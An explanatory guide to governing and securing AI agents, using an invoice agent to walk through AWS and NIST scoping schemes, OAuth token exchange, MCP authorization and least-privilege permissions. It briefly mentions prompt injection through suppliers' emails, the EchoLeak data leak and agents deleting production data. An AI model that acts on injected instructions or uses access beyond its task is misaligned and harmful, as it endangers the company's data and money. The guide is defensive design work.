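The boundary between scopes 2 and 3 causes the most trouble, and AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* offers a test for it. If the system can make any change without a person approving that specific change, it is in scope 3 or higher. In scope 2, Dana must therefore approve each update_invoice and send_mail call, but the two read-only calls don't need her approval. If the company then decides that changes to due dates are too trivial to need approval, the agent moves to scope 3, even if every payment still needs two signatures. A general instruction from Dana to "do whatever is needed"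 doesn't keep the agent in scope 2, because she hasn't approved any specific change.

Sending an email should also count as a change, though this is less obvious because it leaves the company's own records almost as they were. In AWS's example, the scope 2 assistant has to ask before it sends a meeting invitation, and an email to a supplier can do more damage.

The same framework also lists typical features of each scope, which can conflict with the test. A scope 2 system typically has a fixed set of tools and a simple, linear workflow, while a scope 3 system selects tools dynamically and follows branches. An invoice agent that chooses freely among its tools but asks before every change has scope 3 features, but it is scope 2 under the test. The test is the better guide because Dana's refusal stops a wrong email no matter how complicated the workflow that led to it.

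AWS had an earlier matrix for generative AI in general. With both matrices, the team determines the scope and then applies the controls for that scope. The newer matrix arranges the controls along six dimensions, and moving the invoice agent from scope 2 to scope 3 changes the controls in all six.

| Dimension | Scope 2: Dana approves each change | Scope 3: the agent acts after Dana asks |
|---|---|---|
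| Identity | Authenticate the user and the service, and verify who approves | Also authenticate the agent and delegate authority to it |
| Data, memory and state | Mostly read permissions, with approval for changes | Permissions that depend on context and rise only when a task needs them |
| Audit and logging | Record the agent's recommendations and the person's decisions | Record every action and the reasoning behind it |
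| Agent and model controls | Enforce the approval step | Isolate tool calls and manage long-running processes |
| Boundaries and policies | A person approves any change to the limits | Software evaluates the limits while the agent runs |
| Orchestration | Tools become available after approval | The agent combines tools as it goes |

If every change needs approval, the company mainly has to protect the approval step. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* shifts the emphasis in scope 3 to continuous monitoring and a reliable way to switch the agent off.

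The two classifications disagree in places. The matrix introduces authentication of the agent itself only in scope 3, whereas the six-capability guide recommends it for agentic applications generally. The guide's advice is safer because, even when Dana approves a change, the log should show whether she or the agent made it. The matrix also lists "self-adjusting boundaries" among the controls for full agency, which is hard to reconcile with AWS's 2026 advice to start with fixed controls outside the agent, some of them permanent. A payment limit that can adjust itself gives less protection than a fixed one, particularly for the agents with the least supervision.

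### What the four scopes merge

The matrix distinguishes agency from autonomy but puts both on a single scale, so they rise together from one scope to the next. Ken Huang, who runs DistributedApps.ai, criticises this in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (2025), published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Huang gives the example of a fraud detector that searches millions of transactions a day without being prompted but can only flag suspicious ones. It only reads data, as in scope 1, but starts its own work, as in scope 4.

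He also objects to the label "no agency". An agent that can only read still decides what to search for, which sources to open and how to combine the results, and any of these can expose confidential data. EchoLeak supports his objection, because Copilot leaked data while working in a way close to AWS's scope 1. AWS lists prompt injection among the challenges of scope 1, but its governance framework describes the risk as limited because the system cannot take direct action. A company that read only the second statement might well give too little attention to an agent with read_mail and read_invoice.

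Huang's alternative is a three-by-three grid. The rows are read-only, write-only, and read and write, and the columns are low, medium and high autonomy. He calls the columns levels of "agency", which is the opposite of how AWS uses the word. Each row and column has a value from 1 to 3, and the risk score is the row's value times the column's. The invoice agent reads and writes, so it scores 3 × 1 = 3 if Dana approves everything, 3 × 2 = 6 if only risky actions need approval, and 3 × 3 = 9 if people review its work afterwards. The fraud detector scores 1 × 3 = 3.

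The grid is a clear improvement for describing a system. The score is less convincing, since nothing shows that writing is exactly twice as dangerous as reading, and the invoice agent and the fraud detector both score 3 for different reasons. The invoice agent might corrupt a supplier's record with Dana's approval, while the fraud detector might leak a bank's transaction history. Neither scheme accounts for quantity, so access to 5,000 records is classified the same way as access to 200,000. Neither distinguishes a change inside the company from a message that leaves it, such as the invoice agent's update_invoice and send_mail.

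### Other ways of sorting

NIST starts from controls that organisations already use. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for any kind of information system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts this catalogue to a particular technology by selecting controls, modifying them, adding guidance and setting values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, the catalogue has a control for ending sessions automatically and lets each organisation decide when. An overlay for agents could specify that a session ends when the task ends.

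NIST (2025) proposed overlays for five use cases in August 2025: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, several agents working together, and the practices of AI developers. Digital Health Insights' summary of the proposal gives workplace copilots and coding assistants as examples of single agents and says the overlays assume an organisation already has baseline controls. The invoice agent is a single-agent system. If the company splits it into one agent that reads mail and another that pays, it becomes a multi-agent system, even with the same five tools and permissions. The split adds the risk that one agent trusts another's bad request, but it would not change the system's classification under AWS's six capabilities.

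The project took the name COSIS on 20 October 2026, after the White House's order on terminology. As of early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* included a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive systems, dated January 2026, but no overlay for agents. A company that wants to follow NIST on agents can use the definitions to classify its system, but must select its own controls from the catalogue.

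NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, organises its guidance by security outcome. It applies the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. An agent's permissions come under "protect", as do those of other users. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) has a related structure of five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies note that it may also apply to those that deploy them.

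The Cloud Security Alliance's 2025 AI Controls Matrix sorts 243 control objectives into 18 families, such as identity and access management or model security. It suits an auditor who wants to check every family, but the invoice agent's controls are spread across many of them. Google's Secure AI Framework maps risks to four parts of a system (data, infrastructure, model and application) and covers agent and plugin permissions in the application part. Microsoft's Cybersecurity Reference Architectures show how protections for identities, devices, applications, data and infrastructure fit together across a whole organisation, so an agent appears as one more thing to protect. IBM's *Generative AI Capability Model* groups the abilities a company needs, such as monitoring prompts for attacks.

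The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gives its examiners a framework that sorts AI systems and agents into risk tiers (OCC, 2026). Classifying by risk can separate the two invoice agents that AWS's capabilities cannot, because paying suppliers overnight is riskier for the business than drafting emails.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Where the invoice agent goes |
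|---|---|---|
| AWS's six capabilities | Function | Inference, tools, agents and end-user applications |
| AWS's scoping matrix | Agency and autonomy | Scope 2 or 3, depending on approvals |
| Huang's grid | Reading or writing, and autonomy | Read and write, with low to high autonomy |
| NIST's overlays | Use case, with controls from a common catalogue | Single agent, or multi-agent after a split |
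| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Security outcome | Mostly "protect" and "detect" |
| AI Controls Matrix | Control family | Spread across several families |
| Google's framework | Layer of the system | Mostly the application layer |
| Microsoft's architectures | Layer of the organisation's technology | Identity, applications and data |
| OCC's framework | Risk tier | Depends mainly on what create_payment can do |

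A company doesn't need all of these schemes. For the invoice agent, it can use the six capabilities and the scope 2 test to draw up a usable list of controls in an afternoon, and later use the control families to find gaps. It has to estimate the damage from a wrong payment whichever scheme it picks.

### Whether agents need a category of their own

Many security specialists would say that agent access belongs under identity, network and application security, and that a separate category adds little. AWS wrote in November 2025 that agents require "fundamentally different security approaches", but in 2026 it told NIST that they require existing practices to evolve, not a new security paradigm.

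The case for a separate category for agents rests on how an agent's parts combine. An ordinary chatbot keeps nothing after a conversation ends, so a successful attack usually affects only that conversation. An agent may store an attacker's input, act on it days later and pass the result to another system. At the invoice company, the mail, database and network teams could each approve their own part correctly without anyone checking how read_mail, read_invoice and send_mail work together. A separate category makes someone responsible for that check. NIST, NSA and CISA, which don't sell security products, also find that agents raise new considerations for preventing and handling incidents.

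The case against a separate category is that the controls are old. Of the nine in AWS's list, roles, token checks and the chain of authentication belong to identity management. Private paths belong to network security, encryption to data protection, and isolation, gateways and rate limits to application security. Traces are a form of logging. AWS's governance framework says its six dimensions are not new security concepts, and NIST's page on use cases describes managing AI risks with methods similar to those for any software. The Amazon Q and Replit incidents also involved an old problem, credentials that were too broad. A separate category can do harm if the agent team writes its own access rules and those rules drift from the company's main ones. When Dana moves to another department, someone then has to remember to remove her rights in two places.

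An AWS guide splits an agent's work into perceiving, reasoning and acting. It concludes that conventional security frameworks can largely handle perceiving and acting, which leaves reasoning as the new part. This seems right about acting, because an invoice service can refuse a bad request from an agent as it would from anyone else. But the guide overstates how well these frameworks handle perceiving, since prompt injection begins when the agent reads the supplier's email.

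It is better to give agents their own heading in the architecture but enforce their rules in the identity, network and application systems the company already has. The company should set those rules by reviewing the agent as a whole, with one person responsible for it. NIST's overlays take this approach, with use cases for agents and a common catalogue of controls. Harvard University's *Best Practices* does something similar on a small scale, with a heading for agents and connectors that asks staff to put external connectors through the same security and privacy review as any other third-party service. It also warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

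A more suspicious objection is that vendors' categories follow their product lines, and the dates are consistent with this. The older edition's category for agents was built around Agents for Amazon Bedrock. AWS News Feed's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* (2025) dates the preview of a newer product family, AgentCore, to July 2025 and the announcement of its gateway to August. IT Brief UK described separate components for memory, identity, the gateway and running agents. Six months after the gateway's announcement, AWS's guide had separate headings for tools and agents. The gateway was the main product under tools, and the runtime and memory were the main products under agents. AWS's *Agents layer*, part of another guide, lists similar controls under a different heading with several of the same products, so AWS's product names vary less than its categories.

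The timing doesn't prove that the products prompted the guidance, since customers who were connecting agents to tools would have created demand for both. NIST, which has no products to sell, also has a category for agents. But it supports only part of AWS's scheme, because it distinguishes one agent from several and has no separate category for tools. The case for AWS's tool category therefore rests on its practical use for systems that have tools but no agent. AWS also tells customers that many systems in scopes 1 and 2 need no tooling beyond ordinary permission policies, which a company trying to sell a gateway to everyone would be unlikely to say.

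A buyer can test the categories by replacing each product name with what the product does. "Use AgentCore Gateway" becomes "send every tool call through a point that checks it", which is still good advice, and the other eight controls also hold up when reworded this way. Omissions are harder to spot. A vendor writing a list around its products has little reason to include removing create_payment from the agent, which costs nothing and protects the company's money better than any of the nine controls.

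## Giving an agent an identity and a user's delegated authority

The invoice service can protect a colleague's records only if each request identifies the user the agent is acting for, whichever tools the agent has. Whether requests include that information depends on how the company connects the agent to its systems.

### Three ways to connect the agent

With a shared service account, the agent signs in with its own secret, which is the same for every user. With the user's credentials, the agent signs in as Dana, using the password or login session she gave it. With delegated authority, the agent has its own identity, and a token records that it is acting for Dana.

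| | Shared service account | Dana's own credentials | Agent identity with delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All 200,000 records, unless the agent's program filters them | Everything Dana can reach, including systems unrelated to invoices | Dana's 5,000 records at most, and fewer if the rules are narrower |
| Accountability | The invoice log names the agent | The log names Dana | The log names Dana and the agent acting for her |
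| Revocation | Disabling the account stops the agent for all 40 employees | Changing her password or ending her sessions interrupts her own work too | The company can withdraw Dana's grant or disable the agent, and she keeps her own access |

If an agent uses Dana's credentials, the service correctly returns only her invoices, but nobody can tell afterwards whether Dana or the model entered a wrong due date. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, because any service that receives the agent's requests cannot distinguish it from the user. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on old identity mistakes that agents are reviving, warns that impersonation is particularly damaging in financial transactions, where a company must be able to show who did what. If Dana has given her password to an agent, she can plausibly deny any payment made in her name.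 The same problem can arise without a shared password when an employee runs an agent on her laptop under her own account.

*OAuth* is the standard behind most access tokens. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), points out that an ordinary OAuth token can already name the user in one field and the agent in another. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, concludes that developers who apply OAuth to agents without modification end up with impersonation or with broad, permanent keys. That conclusion is too pessimistic for a single agent, because a token can identify both parties, but it is better supported for chains of agents, where one hands work to the next.

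### Agents with no user behind them

Some agents don't act on behalf of a particular user. For example, the company might replace its nightly reminder program with an agent that finds overdue invoices and writes to the suppliers. No employee has asked for any particular reminder or is allowed to see all 200,000 records.

The reminder agent should have its own authority. OAuth supports this through the client credentials grant, in which a program authenticates as itself and receives a token that names no user. Running the agent on a stored token from whoever set it up is quicker, but the log then attributes the agent's actions to that person. The agent may also stop working when that person leaves, or keep working with a former employee's rights.

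Such an agent needs tighter limits on what it can do, because no user's rights restrict it. It might be allowed to read due dates and supplier addresses in all the records, but not to see bank details or change anything. It should also have a separate identity from the agent that serves Dana. If one agent had both kinds of authority, a programming mistake could make it answer Dana's question with the rights meant for the nightly run, and she would see her colleagues' invoices.

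An agent can sometimes act under a user's authority while the user is away, without its own authority. If Dana asks on Friday for a reminder to go out on Monday, the agent is still acting for her. An authorization server can issue a refresh token, which lets the agent's program obtain new access tokens after Dana has gone home. Her name still appears in Monday's log, and the company can revoke this access without affecting the nightly agent.

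### From Dana's login to the invoice record

A delegated request involves three authentication steps, and Dana's identity has to survive all of them.

1. **User to agent.** Dana signs in through the company's identity provider, which tells the agent's application who she is. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey.
2. **Agent to tool.** The agent's program proves its own identity to the invoice server, for example with a certificate, and presents a token that names Dana.
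3. **Tool to downstream system.** The invoice server authenticates to the database behind it and passes on whose request it is handling.

In the second step, the program attaches the token after the model has chosen a call. The model never needs to see the token, and Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to any credentials. The model therefore has no passwords to reveal, even if a supplier's email instructs it to do so.

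Companies most often lose the user's identity at the third step. If the invoice server connects to the database through one powerful account and doesn't check Dana's rights itself, the earlier steps improve the log without making the data any safer. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* summarises a published AWS example that carries the identity further. Sales and finance staff use the same agent, and each request includes the employee's department. The DynamoDB database returns only that department's records, and Salesforce, which holds customer data, applies its own sharing rules.

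The invoice company would need to make two adjustments before copying the example. First, its 40 employees all work in finance, so a token that carried only their department would let each of them read all 200,000 records. The token must also give the database Dana's individual identity. Second, AWS filters document search results by department in the application rather than in the data store, so a developer who forgets the filter exposes every department's documents. For this reason, AWS recommends separate document collections with their own access policies where stricter isolation matters.

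Some older databases can't distinguish between users who share a connection. The invoice service then has to make the final access check itself, and the company should block everything else, including the agent, from connecting to that database directly.

### A token exchange, step by step

Dana's login token identifies her, but the agent should not send it to every tool. The agent can trade it for a narrower one using token exchange, which is defined in RFC 8693, an IETF standard. For the request about invoice 48213, the exchange goes as follows.

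1. The agent's program authenticates to the company's authorization server.
2. It submits Dana's token as the "subject token", which shows whom it is acting for, and its own as the "actor token", which shows who is acting.
3. It names the invoice service as the destination and asks for permission to read and update invoices.
4. The authorization server validates both tokens and checks that this agent may act for Dana. Her token can itself contain a "may_act" field that names the agents she has authorised.
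5. The server signs and returns a new token, which the program sends to the invoice service with the tool call.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "invoice-service",
  "scope": "invoices:read invoices:update",
  "nbf": 1796378400,
  "exp": 1796378700
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the authorization server that issued the token, "sub" the user, "act" the agent acting for her, and "aud" (audience) the only service that should accept the token. The last two fields give the times, in seconds since 1970, when the token becomes valid and when it expires. Here they are 10:00 and 10:05 UTC on 4 December 2026. The signature prevents the agent from replacing "dana" with a colleague's name.

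The token doesn't specify invoice 48213, so the invoice service still has to check that the invoice is one of Dana's. It can then record both Dana's name and the agent's with the change.

The standard makes the actor token optional. Without it, the new token names only Dana, and the agent is impersonating Dana. Even with both tokens, the authorization server's policy decides whether the new one names the agent, so a developer should decode a real token and check for the "act" field before relying on it. The standard also lets a company accept exchange requests from programs that have not authenticated, in which case anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

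Requesting access to several services in one exchange can give an agent more permissions than it needs. Suppose the program wants to read mail and write to invoices, so it requests the scopes "read" and "write" for both the mail service and the invoice service. Jones and colleagues define the result as every scope at every service, so the agent gets four permissions, including one to send mail. The program can avoid this by making a separate exchange for each service.

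After the exchange, the new token doesn't depend on the old one. If the company cancels Dana's login at 10:01, the invoice service may keep accepting the agent's token until it expires at 10:05. The service can close this gap by checking the token with the authorization server on every call, which adds some delay. Otherwise, the token's lifetime limits how long the agent can keep its access. Jones and colleagues use lifetimes of one minute and one hour in their examples, a considerable difference for an agent that can change records.

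### Why a token must stay at the service it names

If the company skipped the exchange and let the agent use one token everywhere, each request to read Dana's mail would give the mail server a token that also works at the payment service. Anyone who took over the mail server, or found the token in its logs, could then create payments in Dana's name without compromising the agent.

The "aud" field prevents this only if every service checks it, since a stolen token is otherwise perfectly genuine.

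Developers usually break the rule for convenience. The invoice server may have to update the accounting system after a due date changes, and the simplest way is to forward the token it has just received. This works only if the accounting system accepts tokens issued for another service, in which case a thief could use a stolen one there too. The accounting system will also log the call as if the agent had made it directly. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* prohibits forwarding the token and requires a separate one for the downstream system, which the invoice server can get through its own token exchange.

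A service may also consist of many small programs that pass a request from one to the next. For these services, Kasselman and colleagues suggest transaction tokens, a format still in draft. Each token records the details of a single transaction, including its amount, so an attacker who finds one in a crash report cannot use it to pay a larger sum.

A thief can still use the invoice token at the invoice service until it expires. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. As a remedy, NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which makes the sender prove that it holds a matching private key, so a copied token is useless without that key.

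### What MCP requires

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, applies these rules to the connection between an agent's client and a tool server. If a server uses the optional authorization rules, the invoice agent's first connection works roughly like this.

1. The client calls the invoice server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find its authorization server and, ideally, which scopes the call needs.
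2. The client sends Dana to the login page. Its request must name the invoice server as the destination, and so must its later request for the token, even if the authorization server ignores the field.
3. Dana approves, and the authorization server returns a temporary code. The client exchanges the code for a token by proving that it started this login. The method, called PKCE, makes an intercepted code useless to anyone else, and a client must stop if the authorization server doesn't support it.
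4. The client sends the token in the header of every request, never in the web address, and the server checks the audience.

Before the exchange in step 3, the client must also check the issuer's name if the response includes one. Otherwise, an attacker who runs one of several authorization servers could trick the client into handing over a code from an honest server. Model Context Protocol only recommends that authorization servers include the name, though a future version is expected to require it.

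Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists the removal of protocol-level sessions. Servers must now be able to process each request without an earlier handshake. This fits well with checking permissions on every call, though a poorly implemented server can still reuse an old permission decision.

If Dana's token only covers reading invoices and the agent tries to update one, the server can refuse and name the missing scope. Following the specification, the client then requests a new token with both the old scopes and the new ones, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other work. As a result, an agent that starts the morning with one scope may hold five by the afternoon. Short token lifetimes don't prevent this if the client renews every scope. A company can instead have the client start each new task with the minimum scopes.

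The rules have two gaps that matter for the invoice company. First, they cover only servers that the client reaches over HTTP. A server that runs on Dana's machine and communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment instead, so the OAuth checks don't apply to it. Second, none of the steps requires a token to name the agent in an "act" field, so if the company wants its logs to name both the user and the agent, it has to configure its authorization server to supply both names.

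### OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM

OAuth tokens carry permissions, but a company also has to establish who its users and programs are and keep that information current. NIST's concept paper on agent identity, by Booth and colleagues, lists three other standards for this.

| Standard | What it does | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenID Connect | Adds a signed statement of the user's identity to an OAuth login | The agent's application learns that Dana has signed in |
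| SPIFFE | Gives a running program a verifiable name and credentials | The invoice server learns that the caller is the invoice agent |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Dana's account, or the agent's, disappears from all of them when it should |

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, replaces the secret a developer would otherwise paste into a program with a short-lived credential that renews automatically. The platform issues the credential after checking where and how the program is running. Kasselman and colleagues build on SPIFFE because they treat an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program. The credential shows that the caller is the company's invoice agent, but neither it nor any other form of identity can show whether a supplier's email has just misled the model.

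It is less clear how specific an agent's identity should be. Booth and colleagues ask whether its details should be fixed or change with each task. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the lifetime of the workload identity. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), another IETF draft, identifies the particular running instance. For the invoice company, one stable name for the agent and a separate number in the log for each run would probably be enough. The company can then attach permissions to the name, and an investigator can still tell Dana's run at 10:00 from a colleague's at 10:01.

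When a company retires an agent, it has to remove the agent's account from every system where it has one. SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, is a standard for managing accounts across systems, including removing them. It is easy to overlook because it neither authenticates nor authorises anyone.

### Narrowing authority along a chain of agents

Suppose the invoice agent asks a separate mail agent to find the supplier's reply. The invoice agent may read and send mail and may read and update invoices, all on Dana's behalf. The mail agent only needs to read mail. If it receives just that permission, a malicious email can still mislead it, but the mail service will reject any message it tries to send.

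Token exchange can record such a chain by placing one "act" field inside another. The outer field names the mail agent, the inner field names the invoice agent, and "sub" still names Dana. An investigator can read the whole path from the token. However, Jones and colleagues forbid services from using the inner names to decide on access, so the mail service may consider Dana and the mail agent but not the invoice agent.

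The company therefore has to remove permissions at each exchange, rather than give an agent broad permissions and rely on a later service to detect that the request came from a suspicious source. The standard allows an authorization server to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it, so someone has to write that rule. In the simplest version, an agent can receive only permissions that appear in all three of the previous token, its own allowance and the request, so the result can never exceed Dana's own rights.

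*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require "scope reduction" at every step of delegation, but it explains this only as never granting more than the delegator holds. Five agents in a chain could each pass on all their authority and still comply. The proposal's other measures, such as time limits and a maximum chain length, would help, but a company would still have to decide what each agent needs.

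Delegation chains are much harder to trace when they cross company boundaries. *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace the authority back to the original person and verify it. Part of the reason, according to McGuinness (2026) in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, is that existing standards offer the "act" field but no consistent way to represent an actor across different types of token, so two companies may record the same delegation differently. One authorization server can impose a single format inside the invoice company, but a supplier has no reason to adopt that format in its own systems.

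*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for services that don't know the user's company. It is meant to let such a service verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permissions it is using. The design uses three tokens. The first is the ordinary OpenID Connect token about the user. The second describes the agent and can include its limitations. The third is a delegation token, which refers to the other two, sets the limits and expiry, and carries the user's signature. In RFC 8693, by contrast, the authorization server issues the token, and Dana doesn't sign anything.

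They use a medical example to argue for describing an agent's limitations. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. It can read only text, so it misses a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the portal had received a description of this limitation, it could have asked for a human review. Such a description seems useful, but it is only as reliable as whoever wrote it.

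South and colleagues also consider letting users set limits in plain language, but conclude that such instructions are too ambiguous to enforce on their own. Dana might write, for example, that the agent may handle one supplier's invoices but not its contracts. A model can translate this into formal rules for Dana to check, and ordinary software then applies them. This keeps the model's interpretation out of the final decision, as long as Dana reads the rules she approves.

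### Standards still in progress

A company that starts now can build most of this from finished standards, but the parts specific to agents are still changing. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced furthest of those discussed here. It combines existing standards instead of defining a new protocol, and its authors work for companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. By September 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with a version under the group's own name. Adoption means the group is working on the text, not that it has approved it.

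The rest are individual proposals. Kumar's August draft uses token exchange to narrow an agent's authority and ties tokens to their sender. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover consent and delegation through more than one agent. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed naming the agent in the login request, so that Dana could see which agent she was authorising. The idea was sensible, but the draft expired in February 2026, and support for an expired draft isn't a good reason to buy a product.

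NIST hopes to show how such standards work together in practice. The concept paper of February 2026 came from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. The paper sets out five areas of interest:

- identifying agents, so that access systems can tell them from people;
- authorising them, using OAuth and written policies;
- delegating access, with a link between each agent and a specific user;
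- logging, with a link between each action and the agent that took it;
- tracking data flows, so that the origin of a prompt or document can influence what an agent may do.

The last of these goes beyond the usual meaning of identity. A record of where text came from might show whether Dana or a supplier's email prompted an update.

The paper's initial project excludes plain models, systems that only retrieve documents, and external agents from untrusted sources. It therefore covers the invoice agent, but not a supplier's agent that writes to the invoice agent to negotiate a due date. NIST excludes external agents because a company has more control over its own. This is a reasonable place to start, though the supplier's agent is the one whose identity the company is least able to check.

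Comments closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a NIST talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses. According to the NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre has since published a summary of the comments on a new online resource hub and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The next formal step is a draft project description, and the eventual goal is a practice guide with worked examples. As of early December 2026 the centre had published neither, so companies don't yet have a finished NIST design to follow for their agents.

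### Failures and their signs

NIST finds that many early deployments fail for reasons unrelated to new standards. Developers put keys in configuration files, notes and logs, where anyone who can read the file can use them. A static key doesn't expire, often gives access to a whole service and doesn't show who is calling. Companies can easily check for text that looks like a key in their source code, keys created a year ago, and calls from someone's laptop that should come from the agent's server. MCP servers that run locally deserve particular attention because they take their credentials from their environment, which is often set in a configuration file.

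A vault can reduce this risk. *AI Identity* describes one that keeps the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it, so an outsider who copies the reference can't use it. An attacker who controls the agent can still have the vault use the credential, so the agent's permissions matter as much as before.

Logs that name only the user are a sign of impersonation. The company might notice the problem when Dana's account changes 30 due dates in a minute, or sends messages to suppliers while she is on holiday. It can also check by having Dana change one test invoice through the agent and another by hand, then comparing the two log entries. If they differ only in the time and the invoice number, an investigator won't be able to tell her work from the agent's. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions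 have asked for logs that separate what a person intended from what an agent carried out. Such logs would have to name at least the user and the agent.

An agent without an owner is harder to spot because it usually keeps working. The developer who set up the nightly reminder agent may leave, while the agent goes on writing to suppliers under its own authority. The company can find it by comparing its list of agents with its list of current employees. An empty owner field, an owner whose account is closed, and an agent that appears in the invoice log but not on the list all need an explanation. Surace, a commentator quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, wants every agent to have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can access.

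A list of owners goes out of date, however. The company can enforce the rule automatically by renewing an agent's credentials only while its owner's account is active. When the developer leaves, the reminder agent stops within hours, and anyone who still wants the reminders has to take responsibility for the agent or do without it.

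## Setting the agent's permissions

Once each request identifies both Dana and the agent, the company has to decide what the agent may do for her. The agent's code can't determine this, so AWS advises customers whose agents reach cloud resources through MCP to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, and to grant only permissions whose misuse they could accept.

An agent may misuse its permissions by mistake, as when one that clears temporary files deletes production data. Developers often make such mistakes worse by running the agent under their own administrator role. That role is broad because administrators think before deleting anything, whereas an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds.

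### Seven steps for the invoice agent

The company can take its five tools through these steps in order.

1. List the operations behind each tool. The update_invoice tool looks like one operation, but it can change due dates, amounts and bank details, and each of these needs its own permission.
2. Separate reading from writing. A question such as "which of my invoices are overdue?" needs no write permission.
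3. Restrict the resources. Permission to read invoices should specify which invoices, and permission to send mail should specify which recipients, such as contacts on the supplier list.
4. Set a ceiling that no request can exceed. For example, the agent never deletes an invoice.
5. Narrow the permissions to the current task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this over permissions tied to a persistent agent identity, with explicit authorisation for anything beyond the task.
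6. Set an expiry. Dana's request takes minutes, so the permissions for it should lapse soon afterwards.
7. Remove what goes unused. AWS recommends a review every quarter, because developers add permissions with each new tool and seldom take any away.

The third step is easy to skip because the agent works without it. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies mentions a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Both are allowed the right operations, but on far too many resources.

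Removing unused permissions takes some judgement. An agent that helps close the books each December may not use a certain permission for three quarters, so a purely automatic clean-up would break the agent every year. Frequent use isn't a sufficient reason to keep a permission either. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, point out that frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission, but not that it can safely hold it all the time.

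### Effective permissions

Several people set limits on the agent, usually without consulting each other. The team that runs it gives it a role, the security team sets a ceiling for all agents, Dana's manager decides which invoices she handles, and her request defines the task. The agent should be able to do only what all four allow, minus anything that someone has explicitly denied:

effective permissions = (role ∩ ceiling ∩ user ∩ task) − explicit denials

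Each term is a set of operations on particular resources, such as "read invoice 48213", and ∩ keeps only the operations that appear in both sets. Suppose the supplier on that invoice has sent the company 900 invoices, and Dana handles 40 of them.

| Limits in force | Invoices the agent can read |
|---|---|
| Role and ceiling only, through a shared account | 200,000 |
| Role, ceiling and Dana's authority | 5,000 |
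| Role, ceiling, Dana's authority and the task | 40 |

The task limit cuts the records the agent can reach from Dana's 5,000 to 40, but it can't replace the limit on the user. On its own, it would expose all 900 of the supplier's invoices, 860 of which belong to Dana's colleagues. With both limits in place, a mistake in one does less damage. For example, if a developer sets the task limit too wide, the agent can reach Dana's 5,000 records instead of 200,000.

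The company could restrict the task further, to invoice 48213. That would suit a simple question, but the supplier's reply may well cover several invoices, and the agent would then have to stop and ask for more access. Letting the agent read forty records is a reasonable compromise. It is better to let it change only one, because Dana asked about one due date.

An explicit denial overrides every grant. If the company denies all agents permission to change bank details, an agent can't change them even if somebody later adds that permission to its role.

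### The same exercise for payments

For Dana's question about the due date, the task includes no payments. The intersection is therefore empty, whatever the other three limits allow.

Now suppose Dana asks the agent to pay the invoice. The agent's role allows payments of up to $10,000, the ceiling for all agents is $5,000, Dana may pay up to $20,000, and the task allows one payment of $1,800, the amount of the invoice. For amounts, the intersection is the lowest limit, so the agent can pay $1,800.

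The $5,000 ceiling applies to each payment, not to the total. If the company leaves out the task limit, an agent can make 200 payments of $5,000 and spend $1 million without breaking the rule. *Trident* (2026), which describes a security design for agents, warns about such sequences and uses rules that take earlier calls into account. The company also needs a cumulative limit and has to decide whose spending counts toward it. A limit of $15,000 a day for each employee would still allow the 40 employees a total of $600,000 a day.

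In a payment permission, the payee matters as much as the amount. The payment rule in *Trident* permits one payment, up to a cap, to an account from the company's supplier records. The software looks up the supplier and fills in the account, and the rule expires after a successful payment. An attacker's email may still influence which approved supplier gets the money, but it can't introduce a new account number. The rule can only cap the amount because, in the paper's example, the email is the only source for that figure.

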